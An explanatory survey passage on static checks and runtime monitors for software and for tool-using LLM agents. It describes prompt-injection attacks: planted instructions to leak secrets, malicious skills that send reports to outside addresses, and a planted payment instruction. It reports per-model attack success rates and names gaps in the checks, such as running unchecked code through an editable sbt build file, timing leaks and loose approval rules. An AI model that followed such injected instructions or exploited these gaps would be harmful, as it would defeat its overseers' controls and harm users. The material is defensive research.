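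Deciding whether an analyser has found a bug is hard because it may produce hundreds of warnings for one program, and a warning near the bug may be about something else. Researchers usually check whether a warning points to a line that the developers later changed to fix the bug, or whether it disappears after the fix. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors*, a study of five analysers on 102 crashes caused by missing objects, adds two methods, one based on the error report from the crash and the other on the code that the failing test ran. Liu and colleagues warn that studies of these tools sometimes contradict each other and that the results depend on the set of bugs and the method.

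The detection rate is probably this low partly because many bugs don't break any general rule. For example, an analyser can't detect that a shop's program applies a discount twice unless someone has specified how discounts should work. Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) rewrote problems from human code reviews as rules to estimate the benefit of better rules. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), they found that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of all bugs. This estimate assumes that somebody writes the rules, and the experience with JavaMOP shows that new rules can produce many false alarms.

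### Security holes in C programs

Security holes are a better match for static analysers, because developers built many of the tools specifically to find them. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested five free analysers and a commercial one on 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 programs totalling 1.15 million lines of code. They took 111 of the vulnerabilities from an existing collection that puts old vulnerabilities back into newer versions of the programs.

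They counted detections by function instead of by line, because analysers often flag the place where an error does damage rather than its cause. In one program, a size calculation can overflow, and a later line then copies text into a block of memory that is too small. None of the six tools flagged the calculation, but three flagged later lines where the damage could occur.

The result depends on what counts as a detection:

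| Vulnerability counts as detected if the tool flags | Missed by the best tool | Missed by the best combination of tools |
|---|---|---|
| at least one affected function, for any reason | 47% | 30% |
| at least one affected function, with the right class of weakness | 70% | 57% |
| all affected functions, with the right class of weakness | 80% | 69% |

The first row overstates how well the tools perform, because a warning about something unrelated counts if it is in the right function. The last row may understate their performance, since one good warning is often enough for a developer to find the problem.

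By the most generous count, the best combination of tools found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool, but it also flagged an additional 15% of all functions. The programs have 55,203 functions, so someone would have to read roughly 240 more functions for each additional vulnerability. Lipp and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms directly, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities the programs contain, but only 0.4% of the functions were affected by a known vulnerability.

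By the more generous counts, Flawfinder, which mostly searches the text for calls to risky functions, detected about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL, which analyses how data moves through a program. But CodeQL produced no results for one group of programs, even after more than two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted it as detecting none of the 59 vulnerabilities there, out of 192 in total. CodeQL couldn't handle this code in their setup, so the comparison doesn't show that searching text works as well as analysing data flow.

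The study also shows that tests on artificial bugs can be misleading. In an earlier evaluation, the analyser Infer found 79% of the bugs in a widely used collection of small test programs, but on the study's real programs it was among the three tools that detected the fewest vulnerabilities. Artificial bugs are relatively easy to spot because people usually create them by changing a single instruction. The tools in the study date from 2018 to 2020, so current versions may do better.

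Known bugs are also a biased sample. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one static analyser. Developers who use these tools often fix a bug as soon as the tool reports it, so the bug never gets into a collection. This makes analysers look worse than they are. But bugs that every tool and person has overlooked are also missing from the collection, which makes analysers look better. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

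### When developers act on the warnings

Facebook's experience with Infer shows that the way developers receive a warning can matter as much as its accuracy. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole code of the company's Android app. The team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but almost nobody did, even though the team believed it had reduced false alarms to less than 20%.

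It then ran Infer on each code change and posted the warnings as comments in the code review. Developers now fixed more than 70% of the reported problems, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. The warnings concerned changes they had just made and were still thinking about. Between 2014 and 2019, developers fixed more than 100,000 problems that Infer had reported.

A second analyser, Zoncolan, looks for security and privacy problems in Facebook's web code, which had more than 100 million lines at the time. It scans all of them in less than 30 minutes. Facebook says Zoncolan found 43.3% of its severe security bugs, more than manual reviews or outside researchers did, and that people acted on more than 80% of its reports. The company knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan had missed.

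These numbers come from the people who built the tools, and they measure something different from the studies of known bugs. A developer may fix code that could never have failed, and a missed bug is counted only if someone finds it another way. The 100,000 fixes that Infer led to at Facebook are therefore consistent with its missing most of the vulnerabilities in Lipp and colleagues' sample. An analyser can be very useful to a company even if it finds only a small share of all bugs, as long as its reports are mostly right and arrive at the right time.

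Flight-control software needs a stronger guarantee. Airbus has used Astrée, the analyser designed to produce no false alarms, to prove that such software is free of certain runtime errors, including division by zero and out-of-bounds array access. Astrée is also sound. Its designers could achieve both goals because flight-control software avoids many of the features that make ordinary programs hard to analyse, and because they adapted the analyser to the kinds of calculation that flight control needs. Facebook couldn't have done the same for code that thousands of programmers change every day.

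### Proving part of a rule and monitoring the rest

The two methods can also share the work. A static analysis first identifies the places in the code that can't contribute to a violation, and a tool then inserts instrumentation only in the remaining places. Consider a program that clears out old records and then deals with one more:

```
for each a in old_records:
    approve a
    delete a
if x > 0:
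    approve b
delete b
```

The analysis can prove that every deletion in the loop is legal, but it can't prove this for the last line because `x` may be negative. If `b` is never one of the old records, the tool can leave out the instrumentation in the loop. With a million old records, the monitor then processes at most two events instead of about two million, and it still detects an unapproved deletion of `b`.

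If `b` might be one of the old records, the loop may have already approved it. A tool must then keep the approval event in the loop, because without it the monitor would raise a false alarm at the last line. The tool can still remove the deletion event in the loop, because the analysis has proved that the deletion is legal and it doesn't change what the monitor stores. So even at a place it has verified, a tool should remove an event only if doing so can't change the monitor's verdict on any run.

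Eric Bodden's work applies this method to Java, most fully in a tool called Clara. Legunsen and colleagues trace the rule about locking a shared collection to a 2007 paper in which Bodden and colleagues used static analysis to speed up monitoring. For this rule, the analysis can go from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. If the program never creates a shared collection of this kind, no run can break the rule, and the tool removes all instrumentation for it.
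2. Otherwise, the analysis works out which parts of the code can go through such a collection. Code that only handles ordinary lists needs no instrumentation.
3. For the remaining code, the analysis follows the order of the calls. If a function holds the lock the whole time, the monitor doesn't need its events.

The function that sums a list fails the third check because it reads the numbers after releasing the lock. Its instrumentation stays in place, and the monitor reports the violation during the test.

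StaRVOOrS, another tool for Java, uses a theorem prover for static analysis. If the prover can show that a function works correctly for positive inputs but can't show this for other inputs, the monitor checks the function only when the input is zero or negative.

The time saved depends on which statements still need monitoring. Fink and colleagues' analysis would have left a monitor only about 7% of the statements to check, along with the earlier events that each verdict depends on, but the overhead would not necessarily have fallen by 93%. In some of the programs that Guan and Legunsen studied, five or fewer methods produced more than half of all traces. If static analysis verified everything except those methods, the monitor would still have to check most of the traces.

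Static analysis can also reduce the work of monitoring a program after it changes. It finds the classes whose behaviour the change could affect and the rules that concern those classes, so the monitor rechecks only those rules. Guan and Legunsen used 1,210 versions of 35 projects to compare this with a simpler method, which checks every rule but inserts new instrumentation only in changed code. The simpler method was up to 4.53 times faster. Unlike the fastest variant of the analysis-based method, it can't miss a new violation if the tests pass and always behave the same way. However, they chose the projects from those where inserting instrumentation in advance saved the most time, which favours the simpler method.

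Guan and Legunsen followed up on the overhead of instrumentation in *Instrumentation-Driven Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification* (2025). Jiang, Guan and colleagues returned to program analysis in *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification* (2026).

A combined tool can also miss a violation that an ordinary monitor would have caught. Many practical static analysis tools ignore text that the program executes as code. Suppose this text can add a record to the loop's list of deletions without an approval. The analysis then wrongly classifies the deletions as safe and removes their instrumentation, so the monitor doesn't receive the event and can't detect the violation.

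## Experiments with static checks on AI agents

Static analysis examines a program before it runs, but no single text describes what an agent will do. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's program as scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, some of which the agent can rewrite during a run. The main things to check are the code an agent writes, its harness, the packages its users install, and the model's weights.

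### Code that the agent writes

The harness receives the agent's code as text before running it, so a compiler can check it first. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this. The agent writes short programs in Scala, and TACIT runs only those that the compiler accepts.

The check relies on *capabilities*, which are values that a program must have to use resources such as files or network connections. A program that doesn't have the value `f` can't write to the file that `f` stands for, and it can't create `f` itself. Scala's compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A function that takes a text, writes it to `f` and returns a text has the type `String ->{f} String`. A function with the type `String -> String` uses no capabilities, so it is *pure*, meaning it can compute a result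 but can't affect anything else.

Suppose an agent may write to `f` and may work with a secret key, but must not copy the key into the file:

```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)             // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

The first line returns the key inside a wrapper. The agent can work with the key only through functions such as `map`, which applies another function to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions. Computing the length is pure, but the function in the last line uses `f`, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. If the agent prints the wrapper, the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real contents on a separate channel.

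A gate that checks one action at a time would have difficulty catching this leak, because the agent is allowed to read the key and to write to the file. A monitor that observes only one run can't enforce confidentiality either. The compiler enforces it by also rejecting some programs that leak nothing. For example, `map` doesn't accept a function that writes only the word "done" to `f`.

The dynamic language features that make most static tools unsound would also defeat this check. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode", which forbids reflection and unchecked type conversions. Programmers can mark library code as safe by hand, but the guarantee then depends on that code actually being safe. The basic type system has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a further argument.

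The secrecy experiment used a sample software project with a directory of keys and confidential documents. In 120 trials, the agent came across a planted instruction to reveal secrets while doing an ordinary task. In another 11, the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything in the 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Sonnet resisted all 120 planted instructions even without the wrapper, so those trials can't show whether the wrapper helped it. A perfect score with the wrapper is expected because the model never receives the secret text, so the experiment mainly tests whether the implementation matches the design.

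### What the check costs in task success

To test whether agents can still do their work in a safe harness, Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles simulated customer requests for an airline or a shop, with results averaged over ten runs per task. In SWE-bench Lite, it fixes 300 real software problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved with tool calls | Solved with checked Scala |
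|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | shop | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | shop | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | shop | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

On τ²-bench, at most 8% of the programs failed to compile at first, and the agents usually fixed these in one or two attempts. Odersky and colleagues attribute the small gains to structured results and helpful error messages. The gains could also come from letting the agent combine several steps in one program, which would help even without static checks. The experiment didn't include an agent writing unchecked code, which would have separated the two effects.

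*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, found a larger downside. It lets the model's code control the agent's own loop. A program contains a request such as `agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`, and the model writes code to replace it during the run. The compiler checks the new code against the surrounding program and accepts or rejects it as a whole. If the balance is 100 and the code subtracts 50 but then returns text where the program needs a number, the compiler rejects the code and the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would happen before the error appeared.

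Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 400 test cases for the check. Each combines a program with a piece of code that the compiler should either accept or reject, and all of them passed. The tests didn't involve a language model, so they show that the implementation handles the mistakes its developers thought of, but it could still accept other code that it should reject.

On τ²-bench, the stronger of two models solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calling. The paper describes these results as "on par", but the scores in its table differ by about 55 tasks. The weaker model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calling. In one of the four domains, the compiler rejected 89% of the weaker model's code, which prevented that code from doing damage but also from helping the customer. It isn't clear how much of the loss is due to the type check, because the two systems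 differ in design and the experiments used different models.

### What well-typed code can still do

Both groups also ran the attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. One attack in 1,926 succeeded against TACIT, and that was arguably a scoring error. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, so the benchmark counted the attack as successful.

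Eight of 1,898 attacks against LACUNA succeeded. Zhao and colleagues explain that the check limits what the agent can reach, but that an attacker can still persuade the model to misuse something it is allowed to use. For example, if the task requires sending email, the compiler accepts a program that sends a well-formed email to the wrong person.

TACIT's guarantee also doesn't cover external processes. When an agent starts another program, the compiler can't check what that program does, so the only remaining protection is the list of commands the agent may start. Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, together with a sandbox. But `sbt` is a build tool that executes the project's build file, so an agent that can edit this file and start `sbt` can run code that TACIT never checked. This matters a great deal for programming agents, which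 constantly run tests and builds.

An agent could also leak a secret through timing. It could reveal one bit by making a pure function run for a long time if the bit is 1 and stop quickly if it is 0. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee.

### Loops in the harness that may never stop

One common worry about a harness is that it will keep calling the model and never finish. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops that could allow this. Here is a simplified version of one they found in a project called bisheng:

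```
reason = "tool_calls"
while reason == "tool_calls":
    answer = model(messages)
    reason = answer.finish_reason
    messages.append(answer)
```

The loop ends when the model returns no tool calls. The model's output could be anything, so an interval analysis can't prove that the loop will end the way it could prove that a counter reaches 100. The list of messages also grows with every pass, so each call to the model costs more than the last.

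Hou and colleagues' tool, IAL-Scan, avoids the halting problem by answering an easier question, which is whether the code sets a firm limit on the loop. It does this in four steps:

1. Translate the code into a common form. Many harnesses have no visible `while` loop, because the developer only declares which step follows which and a framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan has models of eight such frameworks.
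2. Build a graph of which steps can lead to which others, and find its cycles.
3. Keep the cycles that an agent can enter and that repeat agent actions, make costly calls or add to stored data.
4. Check whether a limit on turns, time or retries covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count if the outer loop can restart it forever.

The static analysis covered 6,549 Python projects from GitHub and produced 340 candidates in 264 of them. A language model then filtered the candidates down to 74, and two reviewers confirmed 68 of those (91.9%), in 47 projects.

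Without the language model filter, the 68 confirmed cases would have come with 272 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 80%, close to the 83% that Legunsen and colleagues found with their Java monitors. The filter makes the tool practical, but its results vary. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. With three other models, it kept between 41 and 54. The high precision therefore comes from combining static analysis with a model judge, which can discard real problems.

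The share of problems that IAL-Scan misses is unknown. Hou and colleagues found seven misses by reviewing alerts from two other methods based on language models. They used these methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, and nobody checked the other 6,285 projects for misses.

"Confirmed" here means only that the reviewers agreed that a loop had no firm limit and that whether it continued depended on results during the run. They didn't have to make it run forever. Many of these loops may always stop in practice because the model eventually gives a final answer, but the warnings are still useful because adding a limit is easy.

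### Proving an approval rule in the harness

A harness can also delegate work, and rules may be lost when it does. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about Goose, an agent whose user had required approval for sensitive tools. Goose started a second agent in automatic mode, and the second agent used those tools without asking.

ETAS is a programming language for harnesses that can express such rules. For an agent that changes a code repository, a developer can write

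```
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

The rule requires the program to request approval before it requests to apply a change. The compiler works out which sequences of requests each function can make, including those in functions it calls. If every sequence complies, the compiler has proved that the program follows the rule, and no monitor is needed for it. If the compiler can't determine whether every sequence complies, it adds a monitor that blocks the violating request during the run. Clara combines static analysis and runtime monitoring in the same way for Java.

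ETAS also tracks requests that have no effect. In a dry run, the harness intercepts each change and writes nothing to the repository, so an ordinary analysis of outside effects would find nothing to check. ETAS still records that the program requested a change and can therefore detect a missing approval before anyone turns the dry run off.

Tan and colleagues prove that their core language enforces such rules. Their compiler also gave the expected result in every test, but the test programs were all written in ETAS. Developers would have to rewrite Python or Rust harnesses in ETAS to benefit.

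The rule is also weaker than it looks, because the paper defines `>>` to require only that the *first* change come after a request for approval. One request therefore covers every later change, even to other records. The rule also doesn't require the person to agree, so the program needs a separate test for that, which the example program includes.

### Third-party skills

Many agents can load *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and templates for a particular kind of work. Users often download them from marketplaces or copy them from web pages. A malicious skill for preparing reports might include an instruction to send a copy of each report to an outside address for "quality control".

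In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether scanners can recognise malicious skills before anyone uses them. They built 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. Ten of the 91 use real skills from a public marketplace. For the other 81, they added attacks to popular harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 50) |
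|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco's static scanner | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, text patterns only | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' own model judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal, a service that checks files with antivirus engines, flagged nothing. Antivirus engines look for known files, suspicious addresses and telltale strings, and an instruction to send a report to an extra recipient contains none of these. The strongest outside scanner flagged 55% of the malicious tasks. The judge in the last row did much better, but Zhuang and colleagues wrote its instructions using their own analysis of plausible attacks and also designed most of the attacks, so it would probably find fewer attacks designed by others.

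False alarms would be a serious problem in a real marketplace. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, SkillScan, at its benchmark rates, would flag about 55 of them along with 792 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because the harmless skills in the benchmark were meant to resemble the malicious ones.

None of these scanners is sound. An analysis could examine a skill's scripts as ordinary code, but the effect of its written instructions depends on the model that reads them. A sound analysis would have to assume the model might follow any instruction in any way, so it would reject nearly every skill unless the harness limited what the agent could do.

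### The same skills in running agents

Zhuang and colleagues then gave the tasks to running agents in a sandbox. They tested every model in a minimal harness and most of them also in a full agent product. The numbers below are successful attacks out of 91.

| Model | Minimal harness | Full product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 33 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 72 (Claude Code) |
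| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 64 (Codex CLI) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 54 (Codex CLI) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | not tested |

A scanner gives each package one verdict, whichever agent will use it. But with identical skills, the number of successful attacks on Claude Haiku rose from 27 in a minimal harness to 72 in Claude Code. In the minimal harness, 56 of Haiku's runs were inconclusive, while in Claude Code it got far enough for the attacks to work, so the increase doesn't mean that it became less careful. The best defender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, blocked or refused 56 attacks but still carried out 33.

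The success rates in the two tables aren't directly comparable, because scanning tests whether a malicious skill is detected, while running tests whether an agent carries out the attack. A scanner should flag a malicious skill even if a particular agent would refuse to follow it. But the scanners also miss attacks that work. Kimi carried out 75 attacks and SkillScan flagged only 50 malicious tasks, so at least 25 successful attacks came from skills that SkillScan had passed.

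The results from running agents also have limits. When files and network records didn't settle the outcome, a language model judged the run. The tasks also cover 16 kinds of harm fairly evenly, but a few kinds dominate in the marketplace, so the percentages don't predict how often an ordinary user would be attacked.

### What verification can prove about a neural network

The reasons for an agent's choices are in the model's weights, so a proof about the weights would be the most direct kind of guarantee. Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks. They choose a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $S$, and try to show that

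$$\forall x\in X:\ f(x)\in S,$$

where $f$ is the function that the network computes. For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1% in each pixel, and $S$ the outputs in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A proof covers all of these images, including the ones nobody has tested.

One method is the interval analysis that also works on programs. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

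$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are in $[0,1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0,2]$ for $y$. This bound is too loose because it ignores the fact that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be positive. If we split the inputs at zero, one of the two is 0 in each half, so $y$ is in $[0,1]$, which proves the property. But a network with $n$ such units may need up to $2^n$ cases, so practical tools combine better approximations with selective splitting.

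The 2022 benchmarks for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are harder to analyse, and the vision transformers that the competition added in 2023 had fewer than 100,000 parameters. One of the models in the TACIT experiment, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion, more than 800 times as many as VGG-16. The tools also run out of time on many problems, and the properties they check usually concern small changes to one input.

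### Why "does not misuse its tools" isn't yet a condition on weights

Faster verification tools wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to define $X$ and $S$. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a range of numbers. A language model's input is text. If an attacker may choose 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible texts. Unlike the set of slightly altered photos, this set has no simple shape, and changing one word can reverse a text's meaning.

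The word "never" also causes trouble. A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Every $p_i$ is greater than zero, so a model that samples from all tokens can always produce a call to the delete tool, however well its developers trained it. The condition would have to limit the probability of such a call over a whole run, in which the model makes many choices and tools keep returning new text.

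The hardest part is defining misuse. If a user writes "clear out the old ones", deleting record 7 may be right or disastrous, depending on what the user meant. $X$ would have to contain every conversation in which the deletion is wrong, and nobody has a formula for that set. Barke and Murali discuss a similar problem with a cooking agent that must recognise "rotten food", which a fallible model may have to judge. If we let a second model define misuse, we could at best prove that the first model agrees with the second.

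Some rules about tools do have a precise definition, such as "The model never calls delete on a record unless its input contains an approval for that record." A gate can enforce this rule without analyzing the weights, by checking the approval before each deletion. So a proof about the weights is least necessary for the rules that are easiest to state as properties of the weights.

The four objects therefore give very different guarantees:

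| Object | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent writes | The code can't use resources or pass on data in ways the types forbid, if the compiler and libraries are correct | Misuse of granted resources, external processes, timing |
| Harness | With ETAS, every sequence of requests follows the stated rule. With IAL-Scan, the tool found no unlimited loop, which is not a proof. | Whether the rule is right, and what the model will request |
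| Third-party skill | A scanner found nothing suspicious | Any attack it failed to recognise |
| Model weights | For small networks, the outputs stay within bounds for a defined set of inputs | Whether an agent will use its tools properly |

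## Formal monitors replayed over recorded agent runs

Static checks don't show which permitted actions an agent will choose. A monitor can check those choices without a live agent, because several security benchmarks publish traces of their test runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran such traces through MonPoly, which checks logs against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. Their rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks, but also almost 30% of harmless runs. This is mostly because the traces lack the events that the rules refer to.

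### From tool calls to events

The traces come from three benchmarks. AgentDojo, the source of the attacks on TACIT and LACUNA, records whether each planted instruction succeeded. STAC has 483 attacks in which a chain of innocent-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. R-Judge has 571 records of agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe.

A script turns each tool call into an event by searching the tool's name for keywords. A name containing "delete", "cancel" or "purge" produces a destructive event, and one containing "confirm", "approve" or "consent" produces an approval event. Calls that match no keyword produce no event, and the basic version of the script also discards the arguments of every call.

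Five generic rules then require an earlier approval for five classes of action:

1. deleting or cancelling something
2. switching off a protection
3. moving money
4. sending data to someone
5. operating a device or changing a configuration

The first rule is approve-before-delete again:

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall a.\ \big(\mathit{destructive}(a)\to\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)\big).$$

In the replay, $a$ stands for the whole run rather than a single object, so one approval covers every later action, whatever the approval was for.

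In chain 395 of STAC, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two calls produce no events, so MonPoly receives approval(395) followed by destructive(395) and raises no alarm. Every chain in STAC is an attack, so MonPoly missed this one. The approval event shows only that the agent called a tool with "confirm" in its name, not that a person agreed. Ferrando (2026) similarly points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved isn't evidence of approval.

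Searching for keywords also caused errors in identifying approvals. The list of approval keywords at first included "ack", meant for "acknowledge", but "ack" also occurs in "slack". Calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` were therefore counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a second error after seeing the first results, and they report both sets of figures. The corrections raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the alarm rate on harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%.

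MonPoly probably didn't cause errors, because three other monitors, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC chains. But the monitors all used the same converted events, so their agreement doesn't show that the conversion was right.

### How often the rules fired

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
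| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo rows cover only GPT-4o without defences. Across the 22 sets of undefended runs that AgentDojo provides, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and alarms on harmless runs ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. STAC has no harmless runs, so its 71.8% detection rate doesn't indicate whether the rules separate attacks from ordinary work.

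The problem was clearest on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 19 of the 24 harmless runs. Legitimate banking tasks often involve moving money or some other risky action, so the rules did little better than a monitor that flags every run.

### Why the rules shrink to a list of risky actions

The alarms on harmless runs are correct verdicts on the rules as written, because those runs do contain risky actions without a recorded approval. In fact, none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval event. This makes $\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{approved}(a)$ false everywhere, and the first rule reduces to

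$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall a.\ \neg\mathit{destructive}(a).$$

The rule no longer depends on the history. It forbids a class of actions, so a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

Kekatos and colleagues checked how often the traces contain the information that history rules need:

| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
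| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of the action | none | none | none |
| State before and after | none | none | none |

Better record-keeping alone wouldn't produce the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message describing the task and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so nobody is there to approve what it proposes. Users in STAC write 2.61 messages on average, and a search of these messages found clear permission in 39 of the 483 chains. Only three of those permissions came before the harmful step, because the attacks rely on the agent taking that step without going back to the user.

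Approvals are common when the agent has to ask for them. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, requires agents to get confirmation before changing any data. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before a change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be a much better test of history rules.

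Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields with every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, the state before, the state after, and how much the source can be trusted. They argue that this would add little overhead because the harness already has this information when it makes the call. But the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve.

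The traces had no timestamps, so they also couldn't be used to test rules with time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs for this, including one for a rule that consent to a data export expires after 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. These tests show that MonPoly handles time limits correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents break them.

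### Two transfers that differ only in the payee's origin

A rule that uses data from the trace can do better. A banking agent might make the same three calls in two runs: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`.

- In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice. The list of transactions shows earlier dealings with the supplier's account, and the agent pays that account.
- In the second, the inbox contains a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The attacker's account number appears only in the text of the email, and the agent pays it.

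The basic conversion reduces both runs to a single event, a movement of money. Ferrando proves what follows from this. Let $\mathit{obs}(\tau)$ be what the monitor receives from run $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer about that run. A monitor that gives the correct answer for every run can exist only if, for any two runs,

$$\mathit{obs}(\tau)=\mathit{obs}(\tau')\ \Rightarrow\ b(\tau)=b(\tau').$$

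The two banking runs break this condition because they produce the same events but have different correct answers. A monitor that receives only these events must get one of the runs wrong, whatever its rules.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore kept the account numbers and wrote a rule about where the payee came from:

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall p.\ \big(\mathit{transfer}(p)\to\mathsf{O}\,\mathit{known\_payee}(p)\big).$$

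An account becomes a known payee when it appears as a sender or recipient in structured account data. The first transfer passes because the supplier's account appears there, and the second raises an alarm because the attacker's account doesn't.

Compared with the generic rule about moving money, this rule reduced the number of alarms on 25 harmless banking runs from 11 to 6 (44.0% to 24.0%), but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0% of 576 successful attacks. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few harmless runs, but across all the models the new rule removed 75 alarms across 700 harmless banking runs. A similar rule for email, which requires the recipient to be in the user's contacts or calendar, reduced alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

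The payee rule still flags the first payment to any new supplier, and it misses attacks that send money to an account the user has paid before. An attacker can also corrupt the history that a monitor relies on, although a stricter rule fixed this in the one case that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

### One true alarm in 420

Successful attacks make up a much larger share of these recordings than they probably do of an agent's ordinary work. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) describe the real share as likely to be small and unknown. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that 1 run in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the rest are harmless. With the AgentDojo rates, a million runs would then produce:

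- 701 alarms from the 1,000 attacked runs (70.1%)
- about 292,700 alarms from the 999,000 harmless runs (29.3%)

The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{701}{701+292{,}700}\approx\frac{1}{419},$$

or about 1 in 420. If 1 run in 1,000 is merely attacked, and attacks succeed as often as in these recordings (28.9%), only about 1 alarm in 1,450 points to a successful attack.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the generic rules are too imprecise to block actions and suggest using them to select runs for human review. Even this use looks optimistic at the assumed attack rate. A reviewer who picked runs at random would find one attack in every 1,000 runs, so the monitor reduces the work by a factor of only 2.4, and it misses 30% of the attacks.

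The payee rule improves the odds in banking from about 1 in 560 to about 1 in 340. The generic rules could flag no more than about 0.07% of harmless runs for half of all alarms to be true. A test with 123 harmless runs couldn't establish such a low rate even with no alarms, because an actual rate of up to about 2.4% would still be plausible.

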